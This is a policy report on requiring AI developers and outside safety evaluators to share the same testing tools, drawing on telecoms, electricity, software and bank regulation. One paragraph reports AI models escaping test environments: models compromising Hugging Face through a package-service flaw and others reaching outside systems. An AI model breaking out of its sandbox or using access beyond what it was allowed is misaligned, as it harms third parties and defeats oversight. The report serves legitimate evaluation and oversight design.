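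AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. It also recommends that they receive, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's earlier test results and the model's known weaknesses. Under the standard, evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

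That last condition is a small parity rule that uses customers instead of staff as the benchmark. It is easy to check because anyone can see what customers get. The general requirement adapts well to different tests, but it is harder to enforce because an evaluator and the developer, who controls the model, can disagree about what access is "sufficient".

### Working like an employee

The embedded assessments that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended in September 2026 go further than AL3 in that they cover the company as well as the model. Evaluators would have the same access as internal risk assessors to infrastructure, staff and documents, so they could check each kind of evidence against the others. For example, if a document states what share of bad behaviour a monitor catches, an evaluator could attack the monitor to test the figure, then ask the people who run it where they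 think it is weak.

Relevant information would be available by default. The developer would have to justify each refusal, rather than the evaluator having to justify each request, and the evaluator could dispute the developer's reason or mention it in a report. This requirement does less to prevent delays, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a review could stall while the developer considers new requests.

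They also recommend that:

- assessments run continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes
- both sides agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before the work starts
- evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months
- developers can redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable
- a named senior employee answers for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body

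They considered letting developers withdraw before publication, which might persuade more companies to take part, but recommended guarantees that a developer cannot block the findings. Their proposals on independence follow the AI Evaluator Forum, which endorsed embedded assessments in 2026. Evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the result.

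Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that if evaluators have access to staff, employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. A private chat channel is much like a parallel tool, but a same-tools rule for tests and monitors wouldn't prevent it.

### From access to shared tools

A system that developers and outside evaluators both use for safety tests could take many of its parts from these proposals. The table separates what the researchers proposed from this report's inferences about what would have to change if the developer's staff depended on the same parts.

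| Part | Proposed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A research API with deeper access for more trusted users (Bucknall and Trager); permissions matched to those of relevant staff (Charnock, Williams and colleagues) | One interface for staff and evaluators, and no official result from anywhere else |
| Versions | Clear labels, and old versions kept available (Bucknall and Trager); checkpoints and helpful-only models (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) | Every official score names the exact model and harness, and evaluators can open both |
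| Test harness | Access to the systems that staff use for similar work (Charnock, Williams and colleagues) | Staff must use the shared harness for official tests; evaluators can rerun, change and extend those tests |
| Service | At least 20 business days (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues); high usage limits (Charnock, Williams and colleagues) | The same queues, computing allowances and repair times for both groups |
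| Usage logs | Records of what evaluators do (Charnock, Williams and colleagues) | Records of what staff do, open to evaluators or a regulator |

The interface would use role-based permissions, which are common in corporate software and attach rights to a job instead of a person. These permissions give the developer an easy way around the rule, because it could put everyone on one interface but define the role of "outside evaluator" so narrowly that it is nearly useless. To prevent this, the staff who run official tests would work under the same role as the evaluators. If that role can't open the logs or can start only ten runs a day, the company's official testing has the same limits. Staff who train models would keep separate roles, since they need permissions that testers don't. The developer would have to justify any remaining difference between insiders and outsiders, as it would justify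 a refusal in an embedded assessment.

Shared versions would help with a problem that longer testing periods create. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably during the 20 business days before its release, so the evaluator may test something quite different from what the public gets. On a shared interface, evaluators would get each new checkpoint when the official testers did. They would still need the old one to tell whether a different result came from the model or from the test, so the stable versions that Bucknall and Trager asked for would matter here too.

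A common harness may make outside evaluators less independent, and independence is one of the reasons for having them. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists methodological independence among the benefits that outside assessments may bring, along with confirming safety claims and adding expertise. To keep that independence, an evaluator could rerun the official test unchanged, then vary its settings, then run tests that the developer didn't write. The first step checks whether the developer calculated and reported its results correctly and honestly, and the later steps check whether the test was a good one.

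For the service terms, the interface could record waiting times, failures and repairs separately for staff and outsiders. If staff jobs typically started within five minutes and similar outside jobs took three hours to start, a regulator could act on the gap.

Usage logs are the part of a same-tools rule with the least precedent in the proposals. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would log evaluators' activity so that the company can detect misuse. A same-tools rule would also need logs of the company's own staff, to show that they use the shared interface. At a minimum, every official score should match a recorded run.

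A developer with a private harness could satisfy that requirement by running each test once on the shared one, so an inspector should also check the log for runs other than the official ones. Staff abort runs, fix a setting and try again, and a tool they depend on will accumulate hundreds of failed attempts. If the log held only a few dozen clean runs, one for each published score, the inspector would have reason to suspect that staff had done their actual testing elsewhere. A determined company could fake the failed runs, but it would need to involve more people in the deception.

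Computing records could provide a further check, though perhaps not yet at every developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR found differences in how thoroughly developers track their internal computing use. Staff logs would also reveal something about what the company is working on. An inspector could often rely on run numbers, times and computing totals, and ask for the contents only when those looked odd.

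### Stolen logins and misused models

The most serious objection to these proposals is security. Attackers would want access to an interface that reaches unreleased models, helpful-only versions and live monitors, and every outside account gives them another way in. The evaluator may also be a small nonprofit with weaker defences than the developer.

The fullest public treatment of the problem is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, matches types of access to types of risk, and lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. Google supported the project. The severity ratings are expert judgements, which the researchers call indicative, and many of the real-world examples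 come from outside AI evaluation, so the framework is better evidence of possible problems than of their frequency.

Stolen credentials are a risk at every level of access. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. The companies had trusted the chatbot's maker, and the tokens alone were enough to get in. Accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends create a similar risk. To reduce these risks, the framework recommends hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, monitoring for unusual activity, and checking the evaluator's security before granting access.

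Evaluators' credentials can expire under a rule that keeps the tools open to them for as long as staff use them, provided evaluators keep the right to new credentials. A developer could also cancel a compromised account immediately. Closing the interface to all outsiders would be harder to justify while staff went on using it. If the interface itself were unsafe, the developer would have to suspend its own official testing too, so a false claim about security would harm the developer, just as exaggerating the cost of its network harms the phone company.

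Misuse of helpful-only models calls for different controls, because a security key would not stop an authorised evaluator from misusing them. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, matching their access to the scope of the evaluation, and limiting how long they can try to defeat a model's safeguards. Logging would deter some misuse, but an evaluator can memorise what appears on a screen, so vetting probably matters more here than any technical control.

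In the RUSI framework, permission to alter a model's internals carries the highest risk, because an intruder could change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it afterwards. Sending prompts and reading test results are among the least risky. A shared interface could let evaluators fine-tune a separate copy in a sandbox, so that changes can't reach the version the company deploys.

### Trade secrets on both sides

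Developers also worry about exposing their methods. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out, and evaluators who work in the developer's office may overhear things unrelated to their assessment. Most of the remedies come from other fields. In American patent cases, for instance, the other side's experts may inspect a company's source code only on secured computers, without taking copies, and every inspection is logged. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar limits on what evaluators can take away, along with confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor.

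They argue that evaluators under such restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor. This is fair for individuals. But an evaluation organisation, unlike an employee, may work with several developers in the same year and could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Separate teams for each developer would reduce that risk, if evaluation organisations had enough qualified people.

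Meta's experience with LLaMA in 2023 supports structured access, though it is sometimes cited as a warning against sharing models with outsiders. Meta gave approved researchers the model's weights, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Researchers who could use the model only through an interface would have had no weights to leak.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass them. If the developer runs and logs the interface, it could easily see the questions. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer that can process data without showing it to the machine's owner, could help. The evaluator would supply the questions, the developer would supply the model, and only the agreed results would come out.

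The technology can't yet support the whole arrangement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-protecting tools in general need to handle very large computations more efficiently. Bucknall and Trager describe a simpler method, proposed by the nonprofit OpenMined, in which the evaluator writes and debugs the test on a mock version of the system, and the finished code then runs remotely on the real one. This limits what the evaluator sees of the model, but without further protection the developer could still read the test.

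For the deepest access, working on site is more practical than working remotely for now. The evaluator uses a company laptop in a company office, so nobody has to expose a powerful login to the internet. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider this safer than offering the same access remotely. It also suits a same-tools rule, since the evaluator can work on the live systems instead of a copy. On-site access is hard to scale, however, because each evaluator needs vetting, a desk and some supervision. Developers could reasonably open prompts, official test records and ordinary reruns to remote evaluators, and keep altered models and live monitors for those on site. The developer's official testers would then have to do the on-site work under the same conditions.

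None of these controls protects a company from embarrassment. A court may order it to hand over documents it has shared with evaluators, just as a federal judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest procedures for handling such orders, but they acknowledge that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would provide no assurance.

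### Interfaces that companies may need anyway

Bucknall and Trager worried that security checks would slow down a company's commercial API. Under a same-tools rule, the checks would slow down its safety staff, who may now work with few restrictions. Separate access would avoid this problem. Some of the slowdown would be a real loss, but some of the controls would be worth having for staff anyway, because employees can also leak secrets, lose passwords and misuse models.

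A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* predicted that companies will build interfaces safe enough for employees they don't fully trust. Companies already have a more pressing reason to build them, because much of their internal work now goes through AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that an agent should get only the tools, permissions and credentials its task requires. Google has described software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person to confirm. A system that can safely contain an agent that may depart from its instructions should need fairly little extra work to accommodate a vetted human evaluator.

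Developers don't have that system yet. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face got out through a flaw in a service that supplied their software packages. Anthropic and Meta have each had models reach other organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments. Giving outsiders logins to environments like these would add to the companies' existing problem, which is a reason to start remote evaluators with the less dangerous functions. It is a weaker reason to keep evaluators out altogether, since the same flaws endanger the company's own testing.

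## Evidence from telecoms, electricity and software platforms

No AI developer has had to share its safety-testing tools yet, but regulators in Britain and the United States have required the owners of telephone and electricity networks to use the same service they sell to competitors. Both regulators later had to add more rules, and their reasons are useful for judging a similar rule for AI developers.

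### Comparable service and identical service

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owned the copper lines to most British homes. It rented them to other phone companies while competing with those companies for customers. The regulator, Ofcom, limited what BT could earn from renting, so BT had a strong motive to win customers by giving its rivals bad service, much as in the sabotage models.

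In Ofcom's *Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2004), Cable & Wireless, a competitor of BT, describes BT's line-rental product for broadband companies as "prohibitively expensive, not industrialised and not fit-for-purpose". In some months of that year, BT engineers missed over 40% of appointments for another wholesale product. BT had sent more than 50,000 staff on a compliance course, but Ofcom concluded that the problem lay in how BT ran its business, which gave it both the motive and the means to treat rivals unfairly.

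Until then, British regulators had relied on equivalence of outputs, which Ofcom called equivalence of outcome. Rivals were entitled to a service comparable to the one BT's retail business got, but the products and systems behind it could differ if the differences weren't material. Ofcom found that BT had little reason to improve products it didn't use, so the regulator had to keep intervening. It also found that small differences added up. Suppose a rival's orders take a day longer than BT's, fail slightly more often, and require a phone call where BT's staff click a button. A regulator might dismiss each difference as trivial, but the rival could lose a lot of customers because of all three together.

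Under equivalence of inputs, BT's retail business has to buy the same product as its rivals, at the same price and through the same systems. Ofcom expected this to give BT better incentives, make violations easier to spot and reduce the need for intervention. Supporters of a same-tools rule for AI predict nearly the same effects. Access parity is closer to equivalence of outputs, because it lets the developer use other systems for its own work.

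### What BT agreed to

Ofcom could have referred BT to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break companies up. Instead, in September 2005, it accepted legally binding undertakings that BT had offered (Ofcom, *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications*, 2005). The middle column of the table follows the definition of equivalence of inputs in the consolidated undertakings (Ofcom, 2014). The last column is an inference about what each element would mean for AI.

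| Element | What BT had to do | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Supply rivals and its own businesses with the same product | The same model versions, test harness and monitors |
| Price and terms | Charge everyone the same and promise the same service levels | The same computing allowances, and the same charges if there are any |
| Timescale | Deliver to everyone on the same timescale | New checkpoints on the same day, and equal waiting and repair times |
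| Systems and processes | Use the same systems as rivals, in the same way and with the same reliability | One queue, one set of permissions and one place to report faults |
| Information | Tell rivals what it told its own businesses about products, systems and plans | The same documentation, lists of known faults and notice of changes |

"The same" meant exactly the same, except for trivial differences, differences that Ofcom approved in writing, and a short list of exemptions that included credit checks, payment procedures and security. The security exemption covered crime, national security, physical security and the safe running of the network, and BT needed Ofcom's agreement for anything beyond that. An AI rule would need a security exemption too, and developers would probably use it more than any other. A similar limit would stop them from calling any inconvenient request a security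 risk.

BT also agreed to put its local lines, and the engineers who maintained them, into a separate division called Openreach, which opened in January 2006. The head of Openreach reported to BT's chief executive but wasn't on the committee that ran the group. Openreach's managers worked in a separate building. Staff bonuses depended on Openreach's performance, and BT couldn't pay them in BT shares. BT's other businesses could influence Openreach's commercial policy only through channels that rivals could also use.

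These rules about staff would be among the easiest to copy. A developer could have a separate team run the shared testing interface and pay that team according to how well it serves both staff and outside evaluators. The people trying to launch the next model would have no say in whose problems with the interface the team fixes first.

### Who made BT comply

The undertakings created an Equality of Access Board to check that BT complied with them. Three of its five members were independent, and the others were a BT non-executive director, who chaired it, and a senior BT manager. The board could investigate complaints and suggest remedies but couldn't give BT orders. It had to report any non-trivial breach to Ofcom within ten working days of learning of it. BT also had to publish performance figures every quarter.

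The built-in payments for delay were small. If BT missed the deadline for supplying ordinary phone lines on equal terms, it owed 25 pence a line for each month of delay, up to a maximum of £1.50 a line after six months. BT's own businesses would have received some of that money. The possibility of a break-up presumably worried BT's management much more. An AI regulator would need a comparable threat, and the most obvious one is to stop accepting a developer's test results as grounds for releasing a model.

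Ofcom also found compliance hard to measure. Many complaints to the board might mean that BT was treating rivals badly, or that rivals had learned that the board would deal with even minor problems. Ofcom decided to read many indicators together rather than set a target for each. An AI regulator would find complaints from evaluators even harder to interpret, because there are only a handful of evaluators and they may not want to annoy the companies they depend on.

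### Where BT did not have to share

BT did not itself use some of the products its rivals needed, such as circuits connecting their networks to BT's. Ofcom acknowledged that neither form of equivalence would help with these products, and suggested setting service standards for them instead. Evaluators likewise may want to hide their test questions from the developer, which the developer's own staff have no need to do. If the software that protects the questions is slow or broken, the developer's work is unaffected, so a regulator would have to set standards for such features directly.

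BT could also avoid depending on a product by building its service another way. Rivals that wanted full control of a customer's line rented the metallic path facility, which is essentially the bare copper wire. Equivalence of inputs applied to this product, but the undertakings did not require BT to use it to supply ordinary line rental. If BT's phone service didn't run on the bare wire product, faults in ordering it would do BT little harm. An AI rule would have the same weakness if it required developers to use the shared interface for "official evaluations" but let them rely on other kinds of evidence when they release a model.

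Moving BT's existing customers to the shared systems took years. According to Ofcom's summary of consultation responses, BT had warned that equivalence would be expensive and very slow for old products, though it could be built into new ones. Ofcom later agreed to longer deadlines, and the amended undertakings gave BT until June 2010 to move 90% of the relevant customers and until the end of 2012 to move 95%. BT could keep serving customers through its older arrangements until they moved.

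Converting existing systems should be a smaller problem in AI, because developers replace their testing software far more often than phone companies replace their billing systems. A rule could apply to developers' next testing software instead of requiring them to convert what they use now. BT accepted a similar obligation when it agreed to design its next network so that rivals could buy access on equal terms from the start.

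### Six million lines

On an unbundled line, a rival installs its own equipment in BT's exchange and uses BT's copper wire to reach the customer. Britain had 123,000 of these lines in September 2005, according to Comms Business' *Broadband competition reaches 6 million milestone*. By July 2009 it had 6,009,593, a figure that MarkJ (2009), in *LLU Unbundled UK Broadband ISP Lines Top 6 Million Milestone*, took from the official who oversaw unbundling. Both articles credit the undertakings for this nearly 50-fold increase.

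The undertakings probably helped, but several other things changed at about the same time:

- Growth was already fast. Britain had more than 210,000 unbundled lines by December 2005, as MarkJ (2006), in *Unbundled Lines Exceed 210,000*, reported, which was a rise of about 70% in three months. Openreach hadn't opened yet, although companies may have been ordering lines because they expected better treatment.
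- Renting had become cheaper or at least more predictable. Ofcom's *A new pricing framework for Openreach* dates the price ceilings for shared lines to December 2004 and for full lines to November 2005.
- Many more people wanted broadband. Britain had about 100,000 broadband connections in 2000 and 8 million by June 2005. The Independent's *BT network arm aims for broadband boost by doubling unbundled lines*, an article on Openreach's first anniversary, attributes new investment partly to this demand and partly to the creation of Openreach.

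In Converge Digest's *UK reaches one million unbundled lines*, Openreach's chief executive credited price cuts, along with new products and systems, for the growth in unbundled lines. The undertakings were partly responsible for the new systems but not for the price ceilings. Nobody can separate the two effects from these totals, because there is no comparison case in which Ofcom cut the price and left BT's systems alone. The totals also measure how many lines rivals rented, not how well BT treated those rivals.

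American cellular markets allow a better comparison, though they address a different question. In the early years of mobile phones, each local market had two cellular companies, one of which usually belonged to a local telephone company. Both needed the telephone network to connect their calls. *Discriminatory Dealing with Downstream Competitors* (Reiffen, Schumann and Ward, 2000) compared different markets at the same time, instead of one market before and after a change, by using local differences in each phone company's share of the connecting facilities.

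Where ownership of these facilities was more concentrated, people got less cellular service and worse quality, as one would expect if the owners were discriminating against rivals. But where ownership of the lines to users was more concentrated, output and quality were higher, which suggests that a combined company can also be more efficient. The researchers describe both findings as "some evidence", and a correlation across markets could have other causes. The study supports the basic worry behind the sabotage models, but it also suggests that separating a company's businesses could make its service worse. In AI, the people who trained a model may know best how to test it, so a rule that cut them off from the testers could make the tests worse.

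### Equally poor service

Ten years after the undertakings, Ofcom gave its assessment of them to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was investigating BT's purchase of a mobile company. The CMA's *Summary of hearing with Ofcom on 5 August 2015* (2015) is perhaps the most useful document in this history for anyone designing a same-tools rule. Ofcom said that equivalence of inputs had reduced BT's ability to discriminate, though BT still had the incentive. If Openreach supplied other companies with poor inputs, BT would have to use them too.

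Openreach had been taking too long to install Ethernet leased lines, the dedicated connections used by businesses and mobile phone masts. Ofcom told the CMA that it had seen no evidence of discrimination in the quality of service. BT's own businesses and their rivals had received the same substandard service. Ofcom had hoped that a company that couldn't discriminate would serve everybody well. When that didn't happen, it proposed a minimum standard for leased lines, and then had the awkward job of deciding how good the service should be.

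This is evidence against the idea that a company will maintain a tool well because it has to use it. BT depended on these lines and still let the service deteriorate. The summary doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that customers had few alternatives, so BT lost little business when everyone had to wait for installation. Saving money on it may have been worth more to BT than speed.

An AI developer is under more pressure than BT was in one respect, because a slow test can delay a launch. But if the shared harness can handle only ten runs a day, the developer can decide that ten runs are enough instead of fixing it. BT couldn't respond to slow installation by deciding that its customers needed fewer lines. An AI rule would therefore need to set a minimum amount of testing as well as a minimum standard for the tools, and it would be sensible to include both from the beginning.

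Equal treatment also allowed customers to buy different products. Ofcom let Openreach sell enhanced products as long as they were available to all, and said it would object only if the basic product was so poor that customers were forced to upgrade. For AI, this suggests that a developer's staff could have extra functions on the shared interface if evaluators could use them too and the basic version was good enough for a proper test.

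### Why Ofcom made Openreach a separate company

Ofcom's next concern was investment. Openreach sold its existing products on equal terms, but BT's group management decided which networks to build next and could favour BT's retail businesses in those decisions. Equivalence of inputs does little to prevent this because it applies only to products the company has built.

In July 2016 BT offered to strengthen Openreach within the existing structure. Ofcom rejected the offer because Openreach would still be a division of BT, and the group's chief executive and finance chief would still be closely involved in running it and could see confidential information that rivals gave Openreach during consultations. That November, Ofcom said it would seek to impose legal separation (*Strengthening Openreach's strategic and operational independence*, 2016). BT agreed to a voluntary version in March 2017.

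Under the arrangement set out in Ofcom's *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017), Openreach would become a company with its own board, strategy and 32,000 employees. It would have a duty to treat all customers equally, but BT would still own it. Ofcom set up a unit to monitor the arrangement, planned to publish reports every year, and kept open the option of making BT sell Openreach.

BT disputed Ofcom's account of its incentives and argued that Openreach had already served the market well. Ofcom had told the CMA that Britain had one of the most competitive retail broadband markets in Europe. The move to legal separation is therefore poor evidence that equivalence of inputs failed, but it shows that Ofcom didn't think equal access to existing products was enough when the network's owner still decided what to build.

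The same gap would matter in AI if a developer never built the tests it would rather not run. Letting evaluators add their own tests would solve only part of the problem, because some tests need expensive infrastructure, such as a realistic copy of a company's network for an AI agent to attack, and the developer has to approve the budget. A rule could let evaluators propose such projects through the same process that the developer's staff use, and require the developer to explain any refusal. Ofcom imposed roughly this arrangement on BT for requests for new products.

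### Taking power from one's own public tariff

American electricity regulation had a version of the same-tools rule nine years before Britain's phone system did. Most American utilities owned both power plants and the high-voltage lines that carry electricity to distant buyers. A rival generator might offer cheaper power but could deliver it only over the utility's lines.

Before 1996, a company that generated electricity often had to ask a utility to carry it. Congress had given the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power in 1992 to order utilities to do this, but the company had to apply for an order after the utility refused. The process was slow and case-by-case, much like giving evaluators access on request and letting them appeal a refusal.

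Order 888, which FERC issued in April 1996, required each utility to publish a tariff of standard terms on which anyone eligible could use its lines. According to FindLaw's summary of the follow-up order, the utility also had to buy transmission under that tariff for its own new wholesale trades. FERC called this functional unbundling. The utility kept its power plants and lines, but its traders had to deal with its transmission side as outside customers would. FERC confirmed that the requirement covered utilities' purchases as well as their sales.

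Order 889, issued on the same day, extended Order 888's equal-access requirement from service to information. Utilities had to post the spare capacity on their lines, and the price of using it, on an electronic system called OASIS. FERC (1997) also upheld a code of conduct that separated the employees who ran the lines from those who traded power. A utility's traders could no longer phone the control room to ask which line would be free the next day, and instead had to check OASIS, where their competitors could see the same figures.

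Utilities kept some discretion under the tariff, and FERC made them post on OASIS how they had used it. AI developers could easily do something similar. Whenever a developer moved a job up the queue, granted extra computing time or delayed someone's access for security reasons, the shared interface could record who got the exception and why. An inspector could then compare the exceptions for staff with those for evaluators.

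FERC also tried to extend the rule to utilities it didn't regulate, such as those owned by towns. These could use another utility's open tariff only if they offered comparable service in return. By the time of the follow-up order, only five had filed tariffs of their own, and 20 had asked for a waiver. An AI regulator could attach a similar condition to a publicly funded test facility, so that foreign developers could use it only if they opened their own tools, though it too might get more requests for waivers than for access.

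### Capacity that never reached the shared system

Order 888 had a large exemption. The order applied to wholesale trades, and utilities could still use their lines to supply their own retail customers without buying transmission under the public tariff. They therefore still had a reason to keep capacity for themselves, and they also calculated how much capacity was left over.

An invented example shows how this could undermine the rule. A transmission line can carry 1,000 megawatts. The utility sets aside 700 for its retail customers and 150 as a safety margin, so it posts 150 on OASIS. If it overstates its retail needs by 100, it posts only 50. Its traders see the same 50 as everyone else, so they follow the rule. But a rival that wanted to sell 150 megawatts to a nearby city now can't, and the city has to buy more of its power from the utility.

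Early on, one industry group complained that the rule effectively let only incumbent utilities trade power by the hour. FERC answered that a utility had to use the tariff for any sale outside its own system. This was correct, but it didn't address the advantage of controlling the rest of the line.

In 1999, three years after Order 888, FERC concluded that functional unbundling hadn't removed the opportunities for discrimination. Utilities still had an incentive to favour their own power plants, and outsiders struggled to prove it when they did. Order 2000 therefore encouraged utilities to hand the operation of their lines to independent regional organisations while keeping ownership. Membership was voluntary, and much of the country, including most of the Southeast, didn't join.

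FERC acted again in 2007 with Order 890, which was aimed mainly at utilities that still ran their own lines. Each utility had been using its own method to calculate spare capacity, so the order required more consistent and open methods. It also required utilities to plan new lines in an open process with their customers. This planning requirement reflected a concern about investment similar to Ofcom's, though FERC came to it from a different starting point. By then FERC could also enforce its rules better, because Congress had allowed it in 2005 to impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

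Computing power could play the same part in AI as the 700 megawatts did on the line. A developer's chips serve customers, train new models and run safety tests. If the company reserves nearly all of them for the first two purposes, its official testers and the outside evaluators will have equal access to what remains, but neither will have enough. A same-tools rule would have to set how much computing power the testing interface gets, or at least require the developer to publish how it decides.

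The other idea worth borrowing is an operator independent of the developer, which could run the shared testing interface, assign computing time and keep the logs while the model stayed on the developer's machines. This would make it harder for the developer to neglect the interface or make it favour its own staff. But the operator would become an attractive target for spies, and it would need people who understand each company's systems, which change much more from month to month than a power line does.

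### Microsoft and the missing manual

Software has had a few similar rules. In 2002 a US court approved a settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The settlement required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces through which its own browser, media player and similar programs worked with Windows, so that competing programs could use them too. Microsoft also had to license the protocols through which Windows computers communicated with its server software.

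A committee of three technical experts enforced the settlement, with the help of staff engineers and access to Microsoft's source code. Most of the difficulty was in the documentation. Microsoft had to write manuals for protocols that its own programmers could understand by reading the code or asking a colleague, and the committee's engineers kept finding gaps and errors in the manuals. The settlement was due to end in 2007, but the court extended parts of it until 2011.

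Microsoft used the same protocols as its competitors throughout, yet this evidently didn't lead it to produce a good manual. A test harness could easily have the same problem. One remedy is to have some of the developer's official tests run by employees who didn't build the harness and who have only the documentation that evaluators get. If they can't work out what a setting does, the developer will learn that the documentation is unclear before outside evaluators run into the problem. The expert committee is also a useful precedent, because its engineers could test the manuals themselves without waiting for a competitor to complain.

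### Apple and the features it shares

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts a related duty on Apple. According to PPC Land's *Apple loses App Store and iOS gatekeeper appeal at EU court*, Apple must let companies that make headphones, watches and apps use iPhone features free of charge, on terms equivalent to those for its own products. This is closer to access parity than to a same-tools rule, because it governs what other companies get and doesn't require an Apple Watch to connect through the interface that Apple builds for its competitors.

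Such a broad duty needed a lot of detail before anyone could enforce it. In March 2025 the European Commission issued two decisions specifying how Apple must comply. One covers nine features that connected devices use, such as notifications on watches made by other companies. The other covers the process by which developers request access to further features. Apple now has a public tracker of these requests, limited to those whose developers agreed to publication. A similar tracker could help evaluators, since outsiders can rarely see what evaluators asked for and didn't get.

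Apple challenged the decision on device features on 30 May 2025, according to iClarified's *Apple Appeals EU Order Requiring iOS Interoperability* (2025). That challenge was still open in late July 2026, according to *Legal Corner* (2026) by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation under the Act on 8 July 2026. The court ruled Apple's argument against the interoperability duty inadmissible, so it didn't decide whether the duty itself is lawful. The argument was inadmissible because the duty was neither the legal basis for the designation nor directly connected with it, according to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

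Apple has also shown that a company can avoid sharing a feature with competitors, without breaking the rule, by not offering it to its own customers. In 2024 it held back several new functions from users in the EU, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, saying the Act's interoperability requirements would put users' security at risk. European customers noticed the missing features and could complain. If an AI developer dropped an awkward safety test, far fewer people would object, and most people would never know the test had existed. That strengthens the case for making certain tests compulsory.

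## Evidence from banks, nuclear plants and car makers

BT's rivals could tell when they were getting bad service, but a faulty safety test can look like a sound one. Bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and car regulators face the same problem, because they depend on measurements that companies make or help to make. The supervisors required banks to rely on their own numbers, the inspectors began sharing instruments with plant operators, and the car regulators eventually moved some of their tests out of the laboratory.

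### Banks that had to use their own risk models

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold as little as they can. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on a standard that required the same proportion of capital for all ordinary company loans, however risky the company was. The next standard, Basel II, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. The most important estimate was the probability that the borrower would default within a year. The higher it was, the more capital the bank needed.

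This gave banks a reason to build optimistic models. The committee responded in part with the use test, which required a bank's official estimates to play "an essential role" in approving loans, managing risk and running the company. The committee explained in *The IRB Use Test* (2006) that a bank that used its estimates only for regulation would have little reason to keep them accurate, but that using them for real decisions creates "an automatic incentive" to maintain their quality (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based"). If a model understated the risk of lending to restaurants, for example, the bank would lend restaurants too much, charge them too little and lose money.

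The case for a same-tools rule rests on much the same argument, but the use test was looser. A bank could use different estimates for its own decisions if it documented the differences and showed they were reasonable. For instance, a bank pricing a ten-year loan needs to know the risk over all ten years. The official estimates didn't have to be the main basis for every decision, and the Basel Committee told supervisors to judge the overall pattern of use.

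The committee also listed warning signs, two of which would also apply to AI. The official estimates might use poorer data than the bank's internal ones, or they might become less accurate without anyone at the bank noticing. Supervisors could be somewhat reassured if both sets of estimates used the same data, computer systems and quality checks. The use test remains in the current guidance, *Credit risk* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.

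### Lower risk for the same borrower

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. The banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements didn't.

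The researchers used the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. For companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, they compared the banks' estimates of the company's chance of default within a year, in cases where only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. That bank's estimates were 22% to 29% lower than the other's. If the other bank put the chance at 1%, the bank with capital at stake would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%.

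The averages for all the loans from the 45 banks show the same pattern.

| | Estimate did not yet affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans that banks had rated as safer defaulted more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk, but Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The researchers calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans had reflected actual defaults. The error was worst among the loans that banks rated safest, which defaulted about nine times as often as the banks had predicted. These are also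 the loans where a small cut in the estimated default rate saves the most capital.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks didn't lower their risk estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The bias was mainly in new loans. Some of it could have arisen fairly innocently, because a company may borrow from whichever bank's model gives it the lowest risk estimate, so each bank ends up lending where its model underestimates risk the most. But a bank that trusted its low estimates would presumably have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.

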